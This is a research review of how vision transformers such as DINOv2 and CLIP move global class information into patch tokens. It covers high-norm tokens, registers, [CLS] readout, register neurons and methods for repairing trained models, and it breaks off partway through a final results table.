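Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, looked for class information in patch tokens without training a probe. They applied the final classifier of a supervised ViT-B/16, which normally takes [CLS] as input, unchanged to the output of one patch token at a time. Its ImageNet accuracy averaged 75.75% across patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one, compared with 84.20% from [CLS]. Since the average is close to the best, most positions must do fairly well, including many near the edge of the picture, where the object often isn't.

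They concluded that the last layer mixes the tokens until all of them contain roughly the same information. The data don't support a conclusion this strong, because a token can encode the image's class and still keep local information that the classifier ignores.

The model also does not use the class information in these outputs, because its classifier takes only [CLS] as input and there is no later layer in which the patch tokens could pass the information on. The same weights process [CLS] and the patch tokens, so the operation that collects class information into [CLS] probably collects it into the patches as a by-product.

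In another experiment, they kept [CLS] out of layers 1 to 11 and inserted it in layer 12 with the same value for every image. The model still classified 78.61% of images correctly. All the image information in [CLS] must therefore have come from the patch tokens in that single layer. The experiment doesn't show which patch tokens supplied it, and a few high-norm ones could have supplied much of it.

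In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu and colleagues suggested that tokens stay strongly tied to their own location throughout the network. Ghiasi and colleagues contrast their result with this, although they also found well-localized features in every layer except the last.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, ranked the classes for each patch token at every layer. They multiplied the token's hidden state by the matrix that the model uses to classify [CLS], which gives one score per class. In the last layer, the correct class ranks first for 60.73% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 67.04% in ViT-B/16 and 72.58% in ViT-L/16. Its rank improves gradually over the layers. This is compatible with a late jump in accuracy, because a climb from 500th to 5th place doesn't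 change how often the correct class ranks first.

A variant that classifies from the average of the patch tokens has the lowest share, 52.09%. This makes sense if its patches hold separate pieces of evidence, since the average can be right even when many patches are wrong.

Patch tokens can't identify the class in isolation. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between different patches in ViT-B/32, the share of patch tokens that identified the class fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Blocking attention between the patches and [CLS] left the share unchanged, so patches in this model get class information from one another rather than through [CLS] readout. In DINOv2, by contrast, Ma and colleagues identify [CLS] readout as a cause of the spread of global information into patches.

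Following Raghu and colleagues, Vilas and colleagues also trained a separate linear probe for each patch position and layer, using ten training images per class. In some inner layers, the probes recovered the class more accurately than the model's own class matrix did. But a token's probe score didn't significantly predict how much the token mattered for the model's decision, so a map of where class information can be decoded may not show what the model uses.

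### Nearby objects and typical backgrounds

We can sometimes read "dog" from an ordinary token even if it doesn't store a summary of the image. The token's patch may show part of the dog, or it may be next to the dog, in which case the token may have picked up information from neighboring tokens. Or the patch may show a lawn, which often appears with dogs in the training data.

Vilas and colleagues measured how much typical backgrounds help identify the class in ViT-B/32, using images with outlines of the labeled object. Patches on the object identified the class 71.91% of the time, and patches off the object 56.24% of the time. When they removed all the object's patches from the input, the remaining patches still identified the class 38.68% of the time.

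So roughly two thirds of the background patches' success doesn't require the object. Only the other 17.6 points may be due to information that traveled from the object into the background. This split is rough because the missing patches leave a hole in the shape of the object, and the position embeddings of the remaining patches reveal that shape, which could inflate the 38.68%. But an image with a hole in it is also unusual input and may disrupt the model, which would lower the figure. Removing the background patches also hurt the object patches, whose share fell from 71.91% to 44.70%.

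*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer sign that information about the object reaches the background. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2 size B with four register tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions ("features") from a large learned dictionary. Theirs has 32,000 features, with an average of eight active per token.

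For many ImageNet classes, the most important features for a linear classifier include what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" feature, which is active over much of the image but not on the object. In their rabbit, fox and cat examples, such a feature is among the three most important for the class. When they mask the object, the feature disappears from the background, so it is not merely a response to background content such as grass.

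This happens in a model without high-norm patch tokens, so it is direct evidence of object information in ordinary background patches. But the evidence is mainly examples, with no measure of how often such features occur or how far from the object they activate. Some of the active patches may just be near the object. The importance scores describe a classifier that was fitted afterwards, so the features may be less important in DINOv2 itself.

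The same dictionary contains hundreds of features that are active only on register tokens. They respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. So some kinds of global information are concentrated in a few tokens, even in a model whose ordinary patches carry evidence about the object.

The Cars result is evidence against every patch holding a full copy of a summary. If each ordinary token in DINOv2 ViT-g held the same information as a high-norm token, in the same form, a probe should identify the car model about as accurately from either, but it is far less accurate with ordinary tokens. The ordinary tokens might hold a coarser summary, enough to identify a car but not its model, or they might hold the details in a form that a probe can't learn to read from so few images.

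Masked autoencoders (MAE) show that class information can be spread over patch tokens with little sign of a shared summary. In *Beyond [cls]*, Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024) used the entropy of the attention weights to measure how evenly [CLS] attends to the 196 patches in MAE at size B. Entropy is highest, at 5.27, when every patch gets the same weight. MAE stays near that maximum in every layer, while models trained to match different views of an image become selective. MAE's [CLS] also attends mostly to itself, and MAE's patch tokens exchange less information with distant patches.

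The patches still hold useful class information. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues trained a lightweight function to weight the patch tokens by relevance, and the weighted sum classified images better than either [CLS] or the plain average, without changing the model. If every patch held the same summary, the choice of weights would hardly matter. So MAE probably keeps the evidence in the patches that show the object.

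### Lazy aggregation

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* makes the broadest case that background patches hold global information. It proposes that ViTs use these patches as shortcuts for representing the whole image, which it calls lazy aggregation, and names two causes. First, training usually compares only the output for the whole image with a label or caption, so the model gets no direct signal about which patches should carry the meaning. Second, attention lets every patch receive content from every other patch. Since photographs contain many background patches, the model can reduce the loss most easily by spreading the object's class into them and then collecting it from there.

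The evidence is based on each patch token's cosine similarity to [CLS], called the Patch Score. For convolutional networks, the average of the final features replaces [CLS]. The Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score lies inside the object's bounding box.

| Training | Convolutional network | ViT | ViT with registers | ViT with selective aggregation |
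|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 55.1 |
| Image-text pairs | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 50.1 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | not reported | 69.7 |

Registers remove the high-norm tokens from both models tested, but the Point-in-Box score doesn't improve, so something other than high norms must make background patches resemble [CLS]. Similarly, when Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 with registers, patch norms stayed stable, but the patch outputs grew steadily more similar to [CLS], and performance on tasks that need local detail declined.

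The chance that a random patch lands in the box equals the box's share of the image, so 42.7% shows a preference for background only if the boxes typically cover more than 42.7% of the image. The contrast with convolutional networks doesn't depend on how much the boxes cover, and neither does the study's finding that background patches dominate the highest Patch Scores in a supervised ViT-B/16.

A patch can also be similar to [CLS] without carrying information about the class, because the two vectors may share a component that is present for every image. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* found that the similarity nearly vanishes after the layer normalization before attention, so it depends heavily on where it is measured. Training a classifier on the top-scoring background patches would test more directly whether they carry class information.

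#### Masking the pixels

The study then masks input patches in order of Patch Score. Masking the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of the image, doesn't reduce the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and sometimes raises it by as much as 1.2%. Masking the lowest-scoring patches instead lowers accuracy by up to 60%. Vilas and colleagues, who ranked patches differently, also found that they could remove up to 60% of the least important patches from ViT-B/32 without losing accuracy.

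So the patches most similar to [CLS] are often ones whose pixels the model doesn't need, which supports the idea that their similarity comes from elsewhere in the image. The study also takes this as support for its claim that the model relies on background patches, but the experiment doesn't test that claim, because a masked patch still has a token. The model can write global information into a blank patch as easily as into a patch of sky. Testing reliance would require changing the hidden states of the background tokens while leaving the pixels alone.

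#### Testing the two causes

The Point-in-Box score of a supervised ViT-B/16 is about 0.42 early in training and 0.44 at the end, while its classification accuracy keeps rising. Background patches therefore resemble [CLS] almost from the start. In DINOv2 ViT-g, high-norm tokens appear only after a third of training, so they may develop later from the same tendency, although the two observations come from very different models.

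To test the role of image-level labels, the researchers trained a size-B model with 28-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones, which lowered the share of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. This is weak evidence about the labels because the experiment didn't change them. Larger patches also change how much of the image each token sees and how many tokens compete for the top score.

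To test global attention more directly, the researchers limited attention in a size-S model to small windows, either in four of its layers or in all of them.

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| all | 63.9 | 59.8 |

Limiting attention to windows in every layer raises Point-in-Box by almost 10 points, as the hypothesis predicts, but also makes the model much worse at recognizing objects. Using windows in just four layers raises Point-in-Box by only 2 points and hardly changes accuracy. Long-range attention therefore seems to contribute, although most of the measured effect comes with a large loss of accuracy.

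#### Selective aggregation

The proposed remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model forms its global vector. It treats the coordinates of each patch token as a signal, smooths that signal with a Fourier filter, and gives each coordinate a stability score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{|\hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$

Here x is the original value of coordinate j in patch i, x̂ is the smoothed value, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For each coordinate, the model picks the K patches with the highest scores and averages their original values. These averages replace the [CLS] output during training. The researchers reason that object patches vary less along the vector than background patches do.

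That reasoning is a little strange, because the order of coordinates in a hidden state is normally arbitrary, but the network trains with the rule in place and can adapt to it. The comparison with simpler rules is more informative. The researchers trained OpenCLIP models of size B with 196 patches, then tested ImageNet accuracy and segmentation on VOC, where each patch has to match the name of what it shows.

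| How the model forms its global vector | ImageNet (%) | VOC segmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| maximum over patches | 53.1 | 71.9 |
| K = 1 | 53.5 | 72.7 |
| K = 49 | 55.8 | 75.8 |
| K = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 |
| K = 196 (all patches) | 55.3 | 13.5 |

Simply taking the maximum over patches gives most of the improvement in segmentation, so the Fourier filter can't be the main reason for it. The improvement comes mainly from leaving some patches out. The patch tokens match the wrong names when all 196 patches contribute. If only half contribute, segmentation is more than five times as good and classification is slightly better.

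This result is the strongest evidence in the study. A model evidently can classify well without spreading class information over all its patches, but it tends to spread it when every patch feeds into the global vector. The high-norm tokens disappear as well, which suggests that they and the [CLS]-like background patches have a common cause, though it doesn't show that they hold the same information.

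### Changing many tokens at once

This evidence doesn't show how much a trained model depends on its ordinary patches, but attention gives a first indication. In 100 photographs, Ma and colleagues found that [CLS] in the last layer of DINOv2 ViT-L gives 41.5% of its attention to patches on objects and 22.1% to ordinary background. Background patches with unusually high attention, most of which are high-norm tokens, get 28.6%. So ordinary patches receive more than twice as much attention as these high-attention patches. But attention weights don't reflect the length or content of the value vectors that [CLS] receives, which may differ between patches.

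Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed whole groups of features from CLIP's patch tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer and sorted the features by how firmly they are tied to a place in the image. To measure this, they took two crops of an image, offset by one patch, and compared where each feature was active in the overlap, where the pixels are identical. They classed a feature as local in scope if it stayed on the same pixels and global if it moved elsewhere.

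The global-scope features activate mostly on high-norm tokens. In CLIP ViT-B/16, their average activation is 83.45 on high-norm tokens and 1.66 on ordinary ones. Ro and colleagues subtracted one group or the other from the tokens and trained a new ImageNet probe each time.

| CLIP model | All features (%) | Global-scope removed (%) | Local-scope removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.82 | 75.54 | 64.86 |
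| ViT-L/14 | 80.82 | 81.28 | 78.30 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 80.69 | 82.11 | 82.89 |

Removing the features most typical of high-norm tokens never lowers accuracy. Removing the local-scope features lowers it by 10 points in the smallest model and 2.5 in the next, but raises it in the third. Either group is thus enough for a fairly good classifier, so class information in CLIP is not confined to the high-norm tokens and seems to be highly redundant.

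However, a feature that responds to a dog's face counts as local here, and it reveals the class very well. The result is therefore compatible with each patch encoding only its own part of the image. The removal is also incomplete, because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct the tokens perfectly and whatever it misses stays in them. A new probe also can't show which information CLIP itself uses.

Lappe and Giese cut [CLS] off from either the register tokens or all the patch tokens in the last layer of DINOv2, then measured how similarly the [CLS] vectors arranged the same images with and without the cut. Cutting off the register tokens barely changed the arrangement at sizes S and B, but changed it more at L and g. In g, the giant model, cutting off the patch tokens changed it less than cutting off the register tokens did.

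The giant DINOv2 without registers behaves similarly. Its [CLS] token is already very similar to its final value one layer before the end, and the last layer adds only small corrections from the patches. So in the largest models, the final step of building the global vector depends little on the patch tokens. Earlier layers may still depend on them, because [CLS] has to get its information about the image from other tokens.

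Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the normal output, with one image per class, and tested it on the output from patches alone. It did poorly in the two larger models. The patches may still contain class information, because a classifier fitted to one set of vectors can fail on another that encodes the same information in different directions. A classifier trained on the patch-only output might have done much better.

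## How global information enters patch tokens

A patch token can pick up global information by copying it from [CLS] or by gathering it directly from other patches. In DINOv2, the patches that end up with high norms first attend strongly to [CLS]. A few layers later, a small set of MLP neurons greatly increases their norms. Different research groups found these two steps, and how the first leads to the second is still partly guesswork.

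### The order of events

Ma and colleagues followed their three groups of patches through the layers of DINOv2 ViT-L: object patches, ordinary background patches, and background patches that get unusually high attention from [CLS] in the last layer. Most patches in the third group are high-norm tokens.

The high-attention patches first stand out at layers 13 to 15 (counting from 0), where they attend unusually strongly to [CLS], giving it up to 40% of their attention. Their norms are still ordinary at these layers and jump around layer 17. [CLS] begins to attend strongly to these patches only around layers 18 to 20. Two other models show the same order.

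| Model | Patches attend strongly to [CLS] | Norms jump | [CLS] attends strongly to these patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | layers 13–15 | around 17 | around 18–20 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | from 12, peak at 16–17 | from 17 | after the norms |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L | from 8 | around 10 | after the norms |

Ma and colleagues therefore propose that the [CLS] readout starts the process. In their account, each readout makes a patch more like [CLS], and the patch's norm grows. The greater similarity then makes [CLS] attend to the patch more. They suggest that this feedback could also lead to lazy aggregation.

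The order of events doesn't prove this. The researchers chose these patches by what happened to them in the last layer, so an earlier difference between patches could have caused both the strong readout and the high norms.

### Limiting the readout

To test for a causal effect, Ma and colleagues capped the attention from each patch i to [CLS], written C, at a maximum Ω:

$$\tilde A_{iC} = \min(A_{iC}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1-\min(A_{iC},\Omega)}{1-A_{iC}} \quad (j \neq C)$$

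If a patch gives [CLS] a weight of 0.4 and another patch a weight of 0.06, capping the weight on [CLS] at 0.1 raises the weight on the other patch to 0.06 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.09. The cap applies in every layer but doesn't directly change how [CLS] attends to the patches.

The table gives results for DINOv2 ViT-L. Norms are averages measured after the next-to-last layer, and the last column is the total share of [CLS] attention that the high-attention background patches receive in the last layer.

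| Cap Ω | Norm, high-attention background | Norm, objects | Norm, ordinary background | [CLS] attention to high-attention background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 523 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 28.6% |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 24.7% |
| 0.2 | 289 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 173 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 13.9% |
| 0 | 124 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 11.5% |

Blocking the readout completely cuts the average norm of the high-attention patches by 76%, while the norms of the other two groups fall by less than 10%. The effect grows steadily as the cap gets tighter, and even a cap of 0.3, which affects only patches that give [CLS] more than 30% of their attention, reduces the norm by a third. The readout is therefore a cause of high norms in this model, but it may not be the only one, since the remaining norm of 124 is more than twice that of an ordinary patch.

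The first test used only 100 photographs, but Ma and colleagues repeated it with 500 on two other models. In DINOv2 ViT-g, full blocking lowered the norm of the affected tokens from 478 to 53, about the same as an ordinary patch. In OpenCLIP ViT-L, it lowered the norm only from 109 to 89, while ordinary patches have norms of about 24. So the readout seems necessary for high norms in DINOv2 ViT-g but accounts for only a small part of them in OpenCLIP. Ma and colleagues suggest that different training may explain the contrast, but didn't test this.

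The averages could also hide new high-norm tokens. The three groups stay fixed, so a patch that becomes high-norm only under the cap still counts as ordinary. In an image with 200 ordinary background patches, one new token with a norm of 500 would raise that group's average by only about 2. The average fell by 4.5 in ViT-L, so it is unlikely that many new high-norm tokens appeared, but a few could have gone unnoticed. Reporting the largest norm in each image would show whether any did appear.

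### What the patches copy

The experiment measured norms and attention, neither of which shows how much class information a patch holds. A linear probe trained on patch tokens with and without the cap would show whether blocking the readout also keeps global information out of the patches.

Strong attention to [CLS] doesn't guarantee that a patch receives information about the image. The cap blocks both the average part of the [CLS] hidden state and the part specific to the image. If the average part alone triggers the growth in norm, a patch could become high-norm without receiving any information about the image from [CLS]. Researchers could test this with mean replacement, which would give patches the average [CLS] value for that layer while leaving their attention weights unchanged. They would then check whether the high norms still appeared.

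Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) give some reason to take this possibility seriously in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*. They trained linear probes on ImageNet at every layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. In the middle layers, the probes predicted the image's class less accurately from [CLS] than from ordinary patch tokens, and [CLS] overtook the patches only in the last layers. In this model, tokens that later become high-norm attend strongly to [CLS] at layers 9 and 10, before [CLS] holds its final summary.

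The comparison favors the patches, though, because Lu and colleagues averaged all the ordinary tokens in an image before training the probe, which makes weak information easier to read. A single patch could still receive a good deal of information from [CLS] at layer 10, but not the finished summary that the last layer produces.

### Why repeated readout makes patches alike

Ma and colleagues also prove that repeated readout pulls patches toward [CLS] in their simplified transformer, which has only attention and residual additions. The proof also assumes that [CLS] has settled on a direction and doubles in length at every layer, as it would if it attended only to itself. The quantity of interest is the largest distance between any patch and [CLS], relative to the length of [CLS]:

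$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\max_i \lVert h_i^\ell - h_C^\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_C^\ell \rVert}$$

If every patch gives [CLS] at least a weight ε at every layer, then

$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell$$

The proof is short. Write $e_i = h_i - h_C$ for the difference between patch i and [CLS]. Since the attention weights sum to one, subtracting the update of [CLS] from the update of the patch leaves

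$$e_i^{\ell+1} = e_i^\ell + \sum_j a_{ij}^\ell\, e_j^\ell$$

where j runs over the patches. Their weights sum to at most 1 − ε, so the largest difference can grow by a factor of at most 2 − ε. Meanwhile, [CLS] doubles in length. Dividing one factor by the other gives (2 − ε)/2, or 1 − ε/2.

For example, if every patch gives [CLS] at least 0.1 of its attention, the bound shrinks by 5% per layer. After ten layers it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% of its starting value. If the share is at least 0.4, the bound shrinks by 20% per layer and reaches 51% after three layers.

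This result predicts that all patches drift. In the simplified model, the norm of every patch also approaches that of [CLS], so no patch stands out. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the proposition doesn't explain why particular patches become extreme or why their norms grow so sharply.

Patches can acquire global information even if they can't read it from [CLS]. Suppose that patches ignore [CLS] and attend equally to all patches, so each one adds the average patch vector to itself at every layer. The average then doubles at each layer, while the differences between patches stay the same size. After ten layers the average is 1,024 times its original length, and every patch consists almost entirely of it. Real attention is far more selective than in this example.

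In at least some trained models, global information can enter patch tokens without the readout. Vilas and colleagues blocked the readout in a supervised ViT-B/32 and found as much class information in the patches as before. The readout is therefore one route for global information, and how much it matters depends on the model.

### The neurons that create high norms

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the high norms of some tokens to specific MLP layers. The researchers recorded the largest patch norm after each attention operation and each MLP, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, high norms appear at the MLP of layer 6. In DINOv2 ViT-L, they appear at the MLP of layer 17, which matches the timing Ma and colleagues found. In both models, strong attention from [CLS] follows soon after.

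An MLP can do this with very few neurons. Apart from a constant, its output for a token with normalized hidden state x is a weighted sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, w_n$$

Here aₙ is neuron n's activation, which depends on the token, and wₙ is a fixed vector of output weights. A neuron with a very high activation adds a long vector to the token, always in the direction of wₙ.

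The researchers averaged neuron activations on the highest-norm patch at layer 6 of OpenCLIP. Most were close to zero, but fewer than 10 of the layer's 3,072 neurons were consistently very active. In layer 17 of DINOv2 ViT-L, fewer than 25 were. These neurons, which the researchers call register neurons, fire at all the high-norm positions in an image and almost nowhere else.

To find them automatically, the researchers first locate the high-norm tokens O(I) in each image I. They then score each neuron n by its average activation at those positions over M images:

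$$s_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{I} \frac{1}{|O(I)|}\sum_{p \in O(I)} a_n(I, p)$$

They search the layers up to where high norms arise and keep the highest-scoring neurons, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2. A high score shows only that a neuron is active where high-norm tokens appear.

#### Moving a high-norm token

To show that the neurons cause the high norms, the researchers moved their activity to another patch. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation in the image, copied it to a randomly chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then developed a high norm and attracted strong attention from [CLS], while the original high-norm tokens disappeared. The method also works for several patches at once, and the researchers used it to arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

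In control experiments on OpenCLIP, moving the activity of the same number of random neurons as register neurons in each layer didn't move the high norms. Giving random neurons the register neurons' very high activations didn't move them either. A large activation is therefore not enough to move the norms, and the direction in which the neuron writes also matters. The output weights of several register neurons are largest in the same few coordinates, such as 408 and 579 of the 768 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, so their contributions add up there. The random neurons examined don't share this pattern.

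The experiment shows that any patch can become a high-norm token if the register neurons fire there, even if the patch isn't redundant. The preference for plain background must come from whatever makes the neurons fire, which the study doesn't identify. The study examined only neurons, and according to the paper, attention layers or position encodings could also contribute.

The selection of high-norm patches begins before the layer where their norms jump. In OpenCLIP, a few neurons at layer 5 and earlier already fire at the positions that will have high norms, and changing these neurons' activations also changes the activations at layer 6.

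#### What happens to the patch's own content

The researchers used the same method to test whether a high-norm token loses the content of its patch. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which writing on an object misleads the model. For example, it may classify a photograph of a dog as a car if the dog has "car" written across it. The researchers used text-recognition software to find the writing in about 1,000 such images, then moved the high-norm activity onto the patches that contained the writing.

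| Change to CLIP | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| none | 50.5% |
| replace the written area with the average pixel value | 7.6% |
| move high-norm activity onto the written area | 7.5% |

Moving the high-norm activity protects CLIP as effectively as deleting the writing from the picture. The researchers conclude that the content of the affected patches is lost from the computation rather than moved to other tokens.

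This is good evidence that the writing no longer influences the output, but information about the word may still be present in the tokens. If later layers take little from a high-norm token's value vector, the information could remain in that token without reaching [CLS]. A probe trained to identify the written word from the affected tokens would show whether the information is gone or whether later layers don't use it. The result also suggests that information about the word hadn't spread far before the intervention, since other patches could otherwise still have misled the model.

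#### Where the image information comes from

Register neurons explain the high norms better than they explain the global information. Each neuron can add only a multiple of one fixed vector to a token, so details from elsewhere in the image must reach it through attention, either before or after the neurons fire.

Test-time registers suggest that a token can gather much of its global information after its norm becomes large. A test-time register starts as a vector of zeros and has no image patch of its own. Once researchers move the register-neuron activity into it, a probe can predict the image's class from its final value about as well as from a high-norm patch token. The register may have collected this information after its norm grew, or earlier, since it takes part in attention from the first layer. Probing an extra token that never receives the register-neuron activity would show how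 much that activity contributes.

### How the two steps fit together

The readout and the register neurons could be parts of one process. In DINOv2 ViT-L, patches copy information from [CLS] at layers 13 to 15, and the register neurons raise the patches' norms at layer 17. Blocking the readout lowers these norms, as expected if the copied information activates the neurons.

Lu and colleagues found a similar split between attention and MLPs in CLIP ViT-L/14, which has about two or three high-norm tokens per image. Tokens that later become high-norm attend strongly to [CLS] and to themselves at layers 9 and 10, and the MLPs of layers 11 and 12 then increase their norms. To separate the two effects, they switched off attention completely from layer 9 to layer 12. Some tokens still became high-norm, but they included tokens that normally do not.

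In CLIP, the MLPs can create high norms without attention in those four layers. Attention at layers 9 and 10 mostly determines which tokens grow in norm, from a set of candidates that exists by layer 8. This could explain why blocking the readout had so little effect on norms in OpenCLIP, although readout before layer 9 might still help create the candidates.

#### Why only a few tokens become extreme

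Lu and colleagues also offer an answer to the question that the proposition leaves open. They found that the candidates suppress one another. When token i attends to token j, it receives a vector v from j, and its squared length becomes

$$\lVert h_i + v\rVert^2 = \lVert h_i\rVert^2 + 2\,h_i\cdot v + \lVert v\rVert^2$$

If v points against hᵢ, the middle term is negative, and the token gets shorter unless v is very long. At layers 9 and 10, the candidates send each other vectors of this kind. A candidate with a small lead therefore suppresses the others more than they suppress it, and its lead grows.

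The researchers tested whether the candidate tokens compete by removing what other tokens receive from the leading candidate at layers 9 and 10, without changing what the leader receives from itself. The other candidates grew larger, and by layer 13 the former leader was much smaller than normal, as expected if the tokens compete. The leader would have been unaffected if each token grew independently.

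When Lu and colleagues prevented all tokens in CLIP from attending to the leading candidate from layer 9 onward, another patch became high-norm instead. When they blocked that one too, the next candidate replaced it, in a roughly fixed order. It would therefore be worth checking for new high-norm tokens in the experiment that caps the readout.

Lu and colleagues report the same qualitative pattern in other models, but their detailed measurements are for CLIP. In DINOv2, the link between readout and register neurons remains a plausible inference. None of these studies measured the register neurons while capping the readout. If the neurons become inactive under the cap, the readout acts through them. Another useful test would be to copy the neurons' normal activity back into the patches while the readout is still capped. If the high norms return but a probe finds less class information than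 usual, the neurons supply the norm and the readout supplies the content.

### Repairing trained models

Ma and colleagues used their account to repair models in three ways. The simplest is masking, which sets the attention from patches to [CLS] to zero in every layer without changing any weights.

Value surgery is meant to remove [CLS]-like content that patches pick up by other routes. Using 500 ImageNet images, the researchers look for directions that repeatedly contribute strongly to the value vector of [CLS]. They then subtract the positive part of these directions from the patches' value vectors in selected layers:

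$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \alpha D\,[D^\top z_i]_+$$

The columns of D are the selected directions, α sets the strength, and the bracket sets negative values to zero. For DINOv2 ViT-L, at most three directions per head are enough.

The third method fine-tunes the whole model. One loss penalizes the model when a few patches attend to [CLS] far more than the rest do, and a second loss preserves the model's global output. Both surgery and fine-tuning keep the mask in place.

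DINOv2 ViT-g correctly locates an object in 52.4% of VOC 2007 images when used with TokenCut, an algorithm that finds objects without labels. Masking raises this to 62.1%, and surgery raises it to 65.3%. A model trained with register tokens reaches 64.8%.

The OpenCLIP results are more informative about the mechanism. The researchers matched patch tokens to class names to segment the images of VOC 2012.

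| OpenCLIP ViT-L | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|
| original | 33.4 |
| test-time register | 35.1 |
| masking | 40.5 |
| value surgery | 43.0 |
| fine-tuning | 45.1 |

In OpenCLIP, masking lowers the norms of high-norm tokens by only 18% but improves segmentation by 7 points. A test-time register, which moves the high-norm activity out of the patches, improves segmentation by less than 2 points. Most of the damage the readout does to segmentation therefore seems unrelated to high norms. This damage probably affects ordinary patches, which is consistent with the other evidence that they carry global information too.

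Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from the extra training rather than the penalty. The OpenCLIP model trained for ten more epochs on two million image-text pairs, and the researchers don't report a model that received the same training without the penalty.

### Separating [CLS] and patches during training

Ma and colleagues conclude that training should restrict the readout from the start, but because of the cost of training, they only repaired existing models. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues trained models from scratch. They did not restrict the readout, but gave [CLS] and the patches separate weights in some of the model's operations.

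The researchers started from the finding that layer normalization already makes [CLS] and patch tokens less alike before attention, by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned scale. Late in DINOv2 ViT-L, some coordinates are large in patch tokens and almost zero in [CLS], so changing their scales changes the patch tokens but hardly affects [CLS]. They reasoned that a model with separate weights for the two kinds of token wouldn't have to learn this workaround.

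They trained size-L models with the DINOv2 method and compared ImageNet accuracy with the average segmentation score on three datasets.

| Separate for [CLS] and patches | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85.4 | 64.5 |
| query, key and value maps in the first third of the layers | 85.4 | 64.7 |
| normalization in all layers | 85.1 | 65.6 |
| both | 85.2 | 66.6 |

Separate normalization provides about half of the improvement and increases the parameter count by only 0.05%. The separate maps alone bring almost no improvement, but they add another point when combined with separate normalization. The full version has 8% more parameters but needs no more computation, because each token still passes through one set of weights.

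Separate weights help whether or not high-norm tokens are removed. All the models in the table use an attention bias, a learned key and value in each head that prevents high norms. Separate weights also helped models with four register tokens and models with neither remedy. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset of everyday scenes, they raised the score from 45.6% to 47.5% with registers and from 45.7% to 47.3% with neither.

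Separation helps most in early layers. With separate normalization everywhere and separate weights throughout the second half of the model, segmentation was 64.5%, no better than the standard model. This is a little surprising if late readout causes the damage, since the strong readout in the released DINOv2 ViT-L happens at layers 13 to 15 of 24. However, the models are different, and Marouani and colleagues didn't measure how much the patches attend to [CLS]. Their results therefore don't show whether separation improves the patches by reducing the readout.

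#### A model whose patches never see [CLS]

One of their comparisons comes closer to testing the readout. CaiT, an earlier design by Touvron and colleagues, processes the patches alone and adds [CLS] only for the two final layers, where it collects information from the patches but they can't copy anything from it. If the readout were the main reason that patches lose local information, CaiT should produce better patches than a standard ViT.

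Trained with the DINOv2 method, CaiT scored lower than the standard model on ADE20K (43.5% against 45.7%) and ImageNet (84.0% against 85.3%). With the attention bias, CaiT was slightly worse on ADE20K (45.3% against 46.2%) but slightly better on street scenes (65.7% against 65.2%) and at detecting objects.

This is evidence against large gains from removing the readout alone, though CaiT also makes other changes. Its [CLS] token has only two layers in which to summarize the image, so more of the summarizing may have to happen in the patches. A fairer test would train a standard ViT in which [CLS] reads from the patches at every layer but the patches never read from [CLS].

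#### The same idea in a small model

In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) tested separate weights on DINO at size S, which has no high-norm tokens. Su argues that high norms are a symptom of a wider problem, in which global information spreads through patch tokens more than their own content justifies.

Su's own remedy changes every attention operation, including those between patches. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every patch always reads at least a little from [CLS] and from every other patch. Su replaces it with a function called entmax-1.5:

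$$p_i = \left[\frac{z_i - \tau}{2}\right]_+^2$$

Here zᵢ is the score for the match between the query and key, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, while entmax-1.5 gives 83%, 17% and 0%. Every token can still attend to any other, but weak matches now get zero weight and contribute nothing.

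| DINO ViT-S/16 | ImageNet (%) | VOC segmentation (%) | ADE20K (%) | Cityscapes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 69.5 | 42.8 | 19.9 | 36.8 |
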